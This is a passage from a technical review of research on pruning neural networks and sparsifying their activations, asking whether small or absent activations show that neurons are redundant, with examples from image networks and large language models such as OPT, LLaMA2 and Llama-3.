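Hu and colleagues did not compare their choices with random ones, but Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) did in *Recovering from Random Pruning*. They pruned VGG-16 one layer at a time, retraining briefly after each layer and for longer at the end. The unpruned network was about 69 per cent accurate.

| How they chose the filters | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, retrained on all the data |
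|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| Lowest mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| Highest APoZ | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% | 67.1% |
| Smallest weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |

The first three columns come from retraining on a tenth of the data. In all four columns, mean activation and APoZ did about as well as chance. Mittal and colleagues concluded that the network recovered because of its plasticity, or ability to relearn what it had lost, rather than because of a good choice of filters.

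*Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), a longer account of these experiments, has more direct evidence of relearning. Accuracy ended at 67 per cent when the researchers retrained the whole network, 66 per cent when they retrained only the convolutional layers, and 8 per cent when they retrained only the fully connected layers. The remaining filters therefore had to change for the network to recover, which would have been unnecessary if the deleted filters had been redundant.

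Mittal and colleagues also tested whether activation statistics limit the damage before retraining. Random pruning did no more damage than the other methods, except in the first four layers, where pruning the smallest weights did less. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because by the time they pruned a given layer they had already pruned and retrained the layers after it, so the network had partly adapted to damage.

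*ThiNet* (2017) found that the method of choosing channels did matter when it compared several in a VGG-16 variant that identifies bird species. Its own method, which chooses channels by their effect on the next layer, was consistently more accurate than APoZ, weight size or random selection, and the paper dismisses random selection as impractical. But when Mittal and colleagues followed ThiNet's procedure on general images with randomly chosen filters, they got 68 per cent accuracy, compared with ThiNet's 69. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) also found random pruning surprisingly competitive, and reported that the length of retraining strongly influenced the result.

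Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested whether the loss just after pruning predicts accuracy after retraining. They removed half the filters in every layer of three image networks, in many randomly sampled ways, and retrained each result. The rank correlation between the loss and the final accuracy was no stronger than 0.19 in any of the three. In a tiny network from which they removed only a fifth of one layer, it was between 0.60 and 0.76 in magnitude. Random samples rarely include an unusually good choice of filters, so the results for the larger networks may understate how much a very good choice would help. Still, if the loss just after pruning predicts final accuracy this poorly, then final accuracy is weak evidence of whether the deleted neurons were doing anything.

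### Removing channels one at a time

Molchanov and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the damage without retraining. They took a VGG-16 that they had adapted to recognise 200 species of bird, removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn, and recorded the change in loss. They ranked the channels by the absolute size of this change and called this ranking the oracle. They then used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the oracle with rankings from scores that take less computation. They did the same for other tasks and for AlexNet, an older image network. The correlations below are for channels within the same layer.

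| Network and task | Mean activation | Standard deviation of activation | APoZ | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.58 |

In the first four rows, channels with small activations tend to matter less, though APoZ is the weakest guide and gradient times activation the best. In the last row, mean activation and APoZ are almost useless. AlexNet appears in both groups, so architecture can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the first four networks were trained on general images and then adapted to birds or flowers. A channel that responds to car wheels would have small activations on pictures of birds and be useless for classifying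 them. Fewer channels would have small activations for that reason on ImageNet, the large collection of general photographs on which AlexNet was originally trained.

The correlations also vary by layer. In the bird network, APoZ had a correlation of 0.10 with the oracle in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.65 in the thirteenth. The thirteenth is the convolutional layer where Hu and colleagues started pruning, so their best results may come from where APoZ works best. Comparing channels across layers is also difficult because raw activations in different layers are on different scales. Over the whole network, mean activation had a correlation of only 0.35 with the oracle, and 0.64 after Molchanov and colleagues divided each layer's scores by their overall size.

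These numbers are a limited test of redundancy. Removing many of the channels barely changed the loss, so their order hardly matters, but a rank correlation still penalises mistakes in it. The loss was also measured on training images, which the bird network already fitted almost perfectly, so the order might differ on new images. A moderate correlation is also compatible with serious errors on individual channels. *Convolution-Weight-Distribution Assumption* (2020) gives an example from the second layer of a VGG-16, where APoZ ranked one filter first for removal and two gradient-based scores ranked it last.

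### Batch normalisation and the size of a channel

In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) objected to the assumption behind all such rankings, that a smaller weight or activation carries less information. Part of their argument is a version of the rescaling symmetry. The other part concerns batch normalisation, which many image networks apply to each channel before the ReLU. During training, it subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$.

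Suppose a filter produces the sums 1, 3 and 5. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.63, so normalisation turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If all the filter's weights were 100 times smaller, the sums would be 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and normalisation would again give −1.22, 0 and 1.22 (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The filter's weights can therefore be as small as we like without changing what the next layer receives.

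This is a decisive objection to ranking filters by raw weight size in such networks, but it doesn't apply directly to activations measured after normalisation. The size of those activations depends on $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the rescaling symmetry applies to these two parameters instead, whereas APoZ depends only on the ratio of $\beta$ to $\gamma$. If the normalised values are roughly normally distributed, a channel with $\beta=-1.28\gamma$ is silent 90 per cent of the time whether $\gamma$ is 0.01 or 100.

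Ye and colleagues proposed pruning channels that are constant instead of channels that are small. At each training step, they shrank every $\gamma$ slightly towards zero, and set it to zero if shrinking would have changed its sign. A channel with $\gamma=0$ has the same output on every image, which is $\beta$ if $\beta$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Like neuron B earlier, it can be deleted once its constant contribution is added to the next layer's bias. This preserves the network's function except near the edges of the image. They then retrained the network briefly.

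Ye and colleagues used this method to cut a small image classifier from 1.99 million parameters to 0.31 million, and its accuracy rose from 89.0 to 89.5 per cent. They also cut ResNet-101, a much larger network, from 44.7 million to 17.3 million, but its error on ImageNet rose from 23.6 to 25.4 per cent. So engineers can prune heavily without assuming that small values are unimportant. But the penalty on $\gamma$ makes channels redundant during training, and Ye and colleagues did not test whether small activations identify the redundant channels in a network trained without it. They also acknowledged that their approach lacked a strong theoretical guarantee.

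### Damage to single classes

By this point, engineers had good evidence that they could delete a large share of an image network's channels if they retrained it, and that a channel's activation size sometimes moderately predicted the damage from deleting it. But the pruning studies judged networks mainly by overall accuracy or loss on one task, and did not examine which features a network lost or whether retraining restored them.

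Overall accuracy can hide large losses on individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single channels, without retraining, from an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Removing a channel that responded to beds lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, so the channel was redundant by that measure. For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Each class had only 200 test images, so some of the smaller drops could be noise, but a 23-point drop is hard to explain as noise.

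Zhou and colleagues also found that the more selective a channel was for one class, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy and the more it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. They didn't measure APoZ, but a channel that responds mainly to one class out of 365 is probably silent on most images. If so, pruning by APoZ would tend to delete these specialised channels, and overall accuracy would barely fall. Their per-class results would also miss features spread thinly over hundreds of channels, because they removed channels singly or in small groups, which would hardly affect such features.

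## Neurons that never fire and activations that are always huge

A channel selected for pruning by APoZ may still fire on a few inputs, and its output may matter for those inputs. It is safer to treat neurons as redundant if they never fire. They contribute nothing to the next layer, whatever their scale or outgoing weights, so an engineer can delete any number of them together.

### Dead neurons in OPT

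In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons that never fire in OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. They studied models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's feed-forward layers use ReLU, so each activation is either positive or exactly zero. They called a neuron dead if it was zero on all of their data, over 20 million tokens of text including encyclopedia articles, legal and medical documents, mathematics problems and computer code.

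In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 per cent of the neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. The 350-million-parameter model had none, possibly because it applies layer normalisation after each block, while the other models apply it before.

Deleting the dead neurons would not change any output on those 20 million tokens. This is the best case for inferring redundancy from small activations, because it covers most of a layer at once and needs neither retraining nor an approximation of the loss.

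However, it may be weak evidence about superposition. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent a limited number of shallow patterns, such as particular words, so a large model can dedicate neurons to some of them. They found 5,351 neurons in the 66-billion-parameter model that each detect a few specific tokens, including one in an early layer for variants of "weather". Later layers represent far more concepts than they have neurons. If this explanation is right, dead neurons are common in the layers that need superposition least and disappear as that need grows.

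Dead neurons in this strict sense also depend on the ReLU. Many language models instead use GELU or SiLU, smooth functions with a similar shape. SiLU is $x/(1+e^{-x})$, so inputs of −1, −5 and −10 give −0.27, −0.03 and −0.0005. GELU multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, so an input of −3 gives −0.004. Apart from rounding, both functions are zero only when the input is zero, though they approach zero as the input becomes very negative.

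*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes a gated layer as standard in modern transformers. The layer multiplies a SiLU gate by a linear term, so a gate value of −0.03 and a linear term of 10 give an activation of −0.3. Counting silent neurons in such a model requires a threshold above zero, and the count then depends on each neuron's scale and ignores its outgoing weights.

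### How much silence rules out

Even with a ReLU, a neuron that never fires on a sample may still fire on other inputs. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the sample has $N$ independent tokens. The probability that it never fires in the sample is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that we can't reject at 95 per cent confidence makes this probability 0.05:

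$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

For 16,384 tokens the bound is about one in 5,500. A neuron that fires less often than that could easily look dead.

| How often the neuron fires | Chance of silence on 16,384 tokens | Chance of silence on 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,500 tokens | 5% | almost 0 |
| Once in 100,000 | 85% | almost 0 |
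| Once in 10 million | 99.8% | 14% |

For 20 million tokens, the bound is about one in 6.7 million. OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens, so a neuron firing at that rate would have fired about 27,000 times, often enough for training to have given it a function.

The bound also applies to only one neuron at a time. To be 95 per cent confident about 10,000 silent neurons at once, we must replace 3 with $\ln(10{,}000/0.05)\approx12.2$. With 16,384 tokens, we can then conclude only that none of them fires more often than about once in 1,340 tokens.

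Real tokens aren't independent, which weakens the bound further. A neuron that detects "weather" may fire ten times in a forecast and then not for hundreds of pages. If firings come in separate bursts of ten, there are only a tenth as many independent events for the sample to miss, and the bound rises to about $30/N$, or one in 550 for 16,384 tokens. If the sample consists of eight documents of 2,048 tokens each, and a neuron fires only in documents on one topic, then the relevant $N$ is eight. Even if the neuron fires in none of them, the topic could still appear in 31 per cent of documents. A sample of English news articles, however large, can't bound how often a neuron fires on Python code.

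This matters for rare features because the average loss is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Suppose a neuron fires once in 5,500 tokens, and deleting it raises the loss by 1 on each of those tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.00018, and perplexity goes from 10 to 10.002. But when the feature appears, the model gives the correct next token only 37 per cent of the probability it gave before. A test on general text would therefore make the neuron look redundant even though the model needs it for text about that feature.

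### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied the largest activations in the residual stream, so their results concern dimensions rather than neurons in the narrow sense. They called an activation massive if its magnitude was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation they reported was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The model has at most four massive activations on a given text, always in the same two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

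These values are also nearly constant. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 per cent of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was 1.1 per cent of the mean. By contrast, an activation of median size in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. The accuracies below are averages over five question-answering and reasoning tests.

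| Replacement | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Their own mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting a few activations to zero destroyed the model, but fixing them at their usual values had almost no effect. A large activation can therefore act as a constant that the model needs while carrying almost no information about the text, beyond marking which token it belongs to. Such an activation is an extreme version of neuron B, the invented neuron that always outputs 2.

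As a control, they set the same number of median-sized activations to zero and saw no drop in performance. This only weakly supports removing small activations, because the control changed just a few values among tens of thousands. Under superposition, we'd expect the damage to appear when many small values are removed at once.

"Their own mean" in the table is the average over only the tokens where the massive activations occur. The average over all tokens is very different. In LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations occur only at the first token, so in a text of 4,096 tokens an activation of −1,277 adds just 0.3 to its dimension's mean absolute value. That is less than the median magnitude of 0.4, so a ranking by mean absolute value could place this dimension among ordinary ones. Its RMS would be at least 20. Ordinary mean ablation, which uses one average for all tokens, would replace −1,277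 with a number close to zero and presumably do about as much damage as zero ablation.

Attention layers let each token draw information from earlier ones. Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, which other researchers call attention sinks. The effect is similar to adding a fixed bias to the attention output, which may be why a model needs such a constant. When Sun and colleagues trained models with an explicit bias of this kind, massive activations did not develop.

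*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant vectors. For example, in a vector of 4,096 coordinates, values of 2,557 and −1,507 give an RMS of about 46. Dividing by this shrinks an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 to 0.004, so whatever else the token represented almost disappears. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) confirms that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and finds that their direction then stays stable. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports them in models that combine ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less compute. They can also be larger than in LLaMA2. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes values in Gemma 3 that exceeded roughly 65,500, the most a common 16-bit number format can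 hold.

Massive activations seem to come from a few true neurons that are nearly inactive most of the time. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) traced them in Llama 3.2 3B to gated neurons in the second layer. Their gate inputs are large and positive at the sink tokens and negative at the others, where SiLU would keep the gate close to zero. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single input channel to one feed-forward layer controls whether massive activations appear. When that channel has an extreme value $c$, a neuron's gate and linear term can both grow in proportion to $c$, so their product grows as $c^2$. The outgoing weights of a few neurons then dominate the layer's output.

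If a model depends on its massive activations, as LLaMA2 does, deleting the neurons that produce them would be disastrous, even though those neurons barely activate on most tokens. Voita and colleagues left out the starting token when they searched for token detectors, because it accounted for most of the activations of many OPT neurons. Leaving it out of a calibration sample could make an essential neuron look almost dead.

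### Critical units that fail together

Sun and colleagues chose what to remove by its size. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a model collapse. They added random noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero, starting with those that changed most, until perplexity had risen tenfold. Most of the units they found belong to the down-projection, which writes a feed-forward layer's output to the residual stream, so they appear to be dimensions of that stream rather than neurons in the narrow sense.

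In 21 models, between 3 and 45 units were enough. Perplexity rose from 10 to $6\times10^{21}$ in Gemma-7B with three units, and from 7.4 to 101 in Qwen2.5-32B with 45. Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four units in Llama-3.2-1B's set.

| Units set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

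Each of the four units looks nearly redundant when removed alone. The four separate increases in loss sum to 0.09, but removing all four together raises the loss by 11.4, over 120 times as much. This interaction is much stronger than in the earlier example of a feature spread over a thousand neurons. There, the error was the square of the summed contributions, so removing four units together could produce at most four times the sum of their separate errors, which here would be about 0.36. Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining units partly compensate until the last one is removed.

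They also compared their method with ranking units by activation magnitude in three models of about 70 billion parameters. Removing up to 1,000 of the units with the largest activations did more damage than removing random units, but far less than removing the three to seven units their method selected. So a large activation doesn't reliably identify the most important units either, though averaging over tokens may have hidden some massive activations, as in the calculation above.

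It remains unclear what the critical units do. Because Qin and colleagues replaced activations with zero, the collapse could come from losing a constant. They argue that the units aren't numerical outliers because the results were the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. That rules out rounding errors but not massive activations, which would be just as large in 64-bit arithmetic. Setting the units to their usual values at each token position would be a more informative test.

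### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

A neuron can also look unimportant because the researcher measures the wrong path to the output. A language model normalises its final residual-stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to give each possible next token a score called a logit. A common shortcut estimates a last-layer neuron's importance by multiplying its outgoing weights directly by this matrix. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons for which this estimate is close to zero even though their outgoing weights are unusually large. These are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens.

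Entropy neurons write to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. Their output barely changes the part of the residual stream vector that determines the logits, but it makes the whole vector longer, so the normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 per cent. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the same token is still the most likely but the model is less confident.

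To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, to their mean activation and measured the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it substantially changed the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small part of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2-7B.

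Entropy neurons needn't have small activations, so they aren't direct evidence against inferring redundancy from small activations. They show that a replacement for activation magnitude can fail badly if it ignores part of the network. Ranking neurons by their direct effect on the logits would mark entropy neurons for deletion, even though they would rank highly on activation size times the length of the outgoing weights.

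Average loss can also understate what entropy neurons do. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong, so the two effects partly offset each other. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a passage of 100 tokens, this neuron became more active on the second copy, where the model can predict each token confidently. Capping its activation at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent. Calibration data with little repetition would therefore give a poor estimate of the neuron's importance.

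*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account by removing the mechanism, layer normalisation, from GPT-2 Medium through fine-tuning. The top three entropy neurons were the same before and after, and they still had large outgoing weights, but ablating them no longer had an effect. The model also became overconfident, with its average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Fine-tuning with layer normalisation left in place also weakened the neurons somewhat, so removing it may not account for the whole change.

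## Setting small activations to zero token by token

Deleting a neuron is permanent, and a neuron that was inactive on 20 million tokens could still matter on the next one. Engineers can avoid this risk by keeping every neuron and zeroing an activation only on the tokens where it is small. Weights multiplied by zero don't affect the output, so the processor can skip fetching them from memory. Fetching weights takes most of the time when a language model generates text for a single user, so skipping some makes generation faster.

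Zeroing small activations token by token relies on the weakest version of the inference, that a model doesn't need a small activation on the input where it is small. But engineers zero a large share of the model's activations at once, and many small losses could add up.

### How TEAL chooses what to drop

Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) introduced TEAL in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* and tested it on several models, including Meta's Llama-3-8B. Each block of that model has seven weight matrices, four in the attention layer and three in the gated feed-forward layer. In the feed-forward layer, the gate and up matrices compute the gate and the linear term, and the down matrix writes their product to the residual stream. TEAL zeroes small values in the input vector of each of the seven matrices. Only the down matrix's input consists of neurons in the narrow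 sense. The gate and up matrices and three of the attention matrices receive the normalised residual stream, so TEAL zeroes dimensions of that stream in their inputs.

The first step is to run the model on generic web text and record the values entering each matrix. For a chosen sparsity $p$, meaning the share of values to remove, the threshold $t_p$ is the size below which a fraction $p$ of them fall:

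$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n P(|x_i|\le t_p)=p.$$

During inference, TEAL sets $x_i$ to zero if $|x_i|\le t_p$ and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The threshold is the same for every coordinate of the vector and every token, so TEAL may set more than a fraction $p$ of the coordinates to zero on one token and less on another.

The second step is to choose $p$ for each matrix. Every block gets the same overall sparsity, but a greedy search divides it among the block's matrices. Starting with nothing removed, the search tries a small increase in each matrix's sparsity and measures how much the block's output changes. The increases are larger for smaller matrices, so that each one reduces fetching by the same amount. The search keeps the increase that changed the output least, then repeats. For Llama-3-8B this takes less than an hour on one processor. Among the three feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-70B,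 the search removed most from the down matrix's input and least from the up matrix's.

TEAL sets none of the unembedding matrix's inputs to zero. Liu and colleagues also left all activations intact in the first half of each context when measuring perplexity, and throughout the prompt on tests where the model writes out an answer.

Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.87 to 6.21 at 40 per cent sparsity, 6.67 at 50 per cent and 9.06 at 65 per cent. The 14 per cent rise at 50 per cent sparsity is noticeable but small for a model that leaves half its weights unused on every token. At that level, the model generated text up to 1.63 times faster.

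An earlier method, CATS, zeroes neurons whose gate output is small but leaves the attention layer and the gate matrix dense, so it must remove many more neurons to reach the same overall sparsity. At 25 per cent overall sparsity, it removed 46 per cent of the neurons in Llama-3-8B and raised perplexity to 6.78, compared with 5.94 for TEAL. At 40 per cent, its perplexity was about 76,000. Reaching 40 per cent in Llama-2-7B meant removing 90 per cent of the neurons, so this collapse reflects the number of neurons removed more than the way CATS chose them.

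### How little the small values carry

Liu and colleagues noticed that activations cluster around zero, though they do not claim to explain why TEAL works. The normalised residual stream looks roughly Gaussian. The vectors inside the attention and feed-forward layers look closer to Laplacian, with a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails.

These shapes allow a simple calculation. For a standard Gaussian with density $\varphi$, the values smaller than $t$ carry a share $p-2t\varphi(t)$ of the vector's squared norm. Half of the values are smaller than 0.674, where the density is 0.318, so the smallest half carries

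$$0.5-2\times0.674\times0.318\approx0.071.$$

For a zero-centered Laplacian with scale 1, half of the values have magnitude below $t=\ln 2$, and they contribute $1-e^{-t}(1+t+t^2/2)\approx0.033$ of the total squared magnitude. The first three columns below come from this calculation, not from measurements of any model. The last column converts the measured perplexities into increases in average loss.

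| Share of values removed | Squared norm lost, Gaussian | Squared norm lost, Laplacian | Rise in Llama-3-8B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| 40% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 50% | 7.1% | 3.3% | 0.13 |
| 65% | 16.8% | 9.0% | 0.43 |

Removing a random half would lose 50 per cent of the squared norm. But a loss of 7 per cent still isn't tiny, because length is the square root of squared norm. Liu and colleagues prove that if the values and the weights are independent Gaussians, the error in a matrix's output is about 27 per cent of the output's length ($\sqrt{0.071}$).

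The share of the squared norm lost to thresholding also matters under superposition. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, and the next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product with its direction. Multiplying each reading by the feature's strength and adding the results gives the squared norm of the vector. After thresholding, the same sum, using the original strengths, gives the squared norm of the remaining activations. Losing 7 per cent of the squared norm therefore reduces the readings by 7 per cent on average, however thinly the features are spread. This average gives most weight to strong features, so a weak one could lose much more than 7 per cent. The earlier example of one feature spread evenly over 1,000 neurons was the worst case, because all the activations were equal and the smallest half carried half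 the squared norm.

The calculation also ignores the sizes of the weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small activation could have a large effect if its outgoing weights are large, and say only that thresholding by size works well in practice. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead ranked neurons by the length of the vector each one adds to the layer's output, which is the size of its activation times the length of its outgoing weight vector. In models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, this gave lower perplexity than ranking by activation at the same sparsity. However, the activation ranking used only the gate, so some of the benefit may come from including the linear term. The method also allowed sparsity to differ between layers. *WiSparse* (2026) reports that small activations are sometimes multiplied by highly important weights. Its weight-aware method was more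 accurate than activation-only methods at 50 per cent sparsity, though it also changed how sparsity varied across the model.

### A conflicting result on the same model

Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They switched off the neurons with the smallest outputs and tested the models on PIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday physics. OPT-6.7B lost less than 5 per cent accuracy with over 60 per cent of its neurons off, but Llama-3-8B and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, lost a lot of accuracy with fewer than 20 per cent off.

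The OPT result isn't surprising, because most of the model's ReLU neurons are already at zero on a typical token. The Llama-3-8B result is harder to understand, because when Liu and colleagues tested the same model on the same questions with TEAL, its accuracy fell from 80.8 per cent to 80.5 at 40 per cent sparsity and 78.9 at 50 per cent.

Song and colleagues then compared several scores on TruthfulQA, where the model writes answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They graded the answers by BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer. Llama-3-8B scored 26.5 with nothing removed.

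| Score used to choose what to remove | 10% removed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation magnitude | 15.0 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Gradient times activation, signed | 20.7 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times activation, absolute value | 18.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Their corrected score | 29.3 | 27.8 | 26.1 | 21.7 | 11.8 |

The corrected score does far better than magnitude. But ordinary attribution scores do worse than magnitude except at 10 per cent, unlike in the image networks that Molchanov and colleagues studied. The signed version may do especially badly because it first removes the neurons with the most negative scores, which lower the probability of the predicted token and can have large effects.

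Song and colleagues claim in their abstract up to 70 per cent sparsity with less than 5 per cent accuracy loss, but the table doesn't support this for Llama-3-8B. Its score falls by more than half at 70 per cent sparsity and by 4.9 points at 60 per cent. They count the 4.9 points as a loss within 5 per cent, although it is 18 per cent of the original score. Only MobiLlama-0.5B stayed within five points at 70 per cent on this test, and it started at just 5.5 and lost a quarter of that.

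### Why scores change once other neurons are off

The corrected score is meant to account for the way attribution scores depend on one another. Each score estimates the effect of removing one neuron while all the others stay on. Suppose a later gated neuron multiplies two earlier activations, 2 and 3, to give an output of 6. The gradient is 3 for the first activation and 2 for the second, so gradient times activation is 6 for both. If either activation is set to zero, the output and the other activation's score also become zero. Adding the two original scores would therefore predict that removing both neurons lowers the output by 12, twice the actual drop.

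Removing one neuron can also raise another's score. Suppose the output is the sum of two neurons' activations, capped at 1, and each activation is 0.7. The sum is over the cap, so a small change in either activation doesn't affect the output, and both scores are zero. If we remove one neuron, the sum drops to 0.7 and the other neuron's score rises to 0.7. A method that calculates both scores in advance and removes every neuron with a score of zero would lose the whole output. The four critical units that Qin and colleagues found may work in a similar way, since turning them off did little damage until all four were off.

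Song and colleagues looked for this dependence in Phi-2 by removing neurons from earlier layers and recalculating the scores in later ones. Scores fell for about 95 per cent of neurons. The changes mattered more for feed-forward neurons than for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, because thousands of neurons have similar scores, so small changes easily reorder them.

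Recalculating the scores after each layer would fix this but would take too long. Instead, they add a correction to each score. If $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $g_i$ is the gradient of the next token's log probability with respect to it, the corrected score is

$$a_ig_i+\frac12|a_i|\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2},$$

where the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. They derive $|a_i|\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$ as an upper bound on the error that removing neuron $i$ causes in later layers' scores, and use half of it because measured errors in Phi-2 averaged a little under half the bound. The derivation treats later layers as linear, so it is only approximate for real ones.

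This formula is close to ranking neurons by activation magnitude. The square root is the same for every neuron in the layer, so the correction alone would rank neurons exactly by magnitude. The correction is also usually much larger than the first term. At most 400 neurons in a layer can have a gradient bigger than a twentieth of the square root, since otherwise their squares would add up to more than the total. Phi-2 has 10,240 neurons per layer, so the correction is at least ten times the first term for at least 96 per cent of them. The formula can reverse the magnitude order of two such neurons only if their activations are within about 22 per cent of each other.

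The corrected score should therefore choose nearly the same neurons as magnitude within a layer. Yet when Song and colleagues removed 20 per cent of feed-forward neurons from Phi-2 and left its attention heads alone, BLEU was 37.5 with the corrected score and 24.3 with magnitude. The published formula can't easily explain this gap, but an unreported difference in how they implemented the two scores might. Until someone resolves this, the comparison is weak evidence that magnitude identifies redundant neurons poorly.

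### Tests on other models

The evidence from other models mostly supports Liu and colleagues. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with a top-p rule, which needs no calibration. The rule keeps the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a fraction $p$ of the vector's total absolute value, and zeroes the rest. With $p=0.8$, the vector (5, 3, −1, 1) becomes (5, 3, 0, 0), because 5 and 3 make up 8 of the total of 10. The rule therefore zeroes more values when a few activations make up most of the total. They applied it only to feed-forward layers, with the same $p$ in every layer.

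They then measured critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99 per cent of its original performance, averaged over nine tasks. All the models tolerated substantial sparsity. True neurons, which are the inputs to the down matrix, tolerated the most. CATS relies on gate outputs, but these tolerated no more sparsity than the layer's inputs did, except perhaps in the largest models.

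Critical sparsity also varied between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by refining a whole passage in parallel, the critical sparsity of the neurons was 83 per cent on PIQA but 51 per cent on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that thresholds calibrated on one kind of text may not suit another. The set of neurons left active in LLaDA also changed a great deal as it refined its answer, so a neuron that could be set to zero at one step was often active at a later one.

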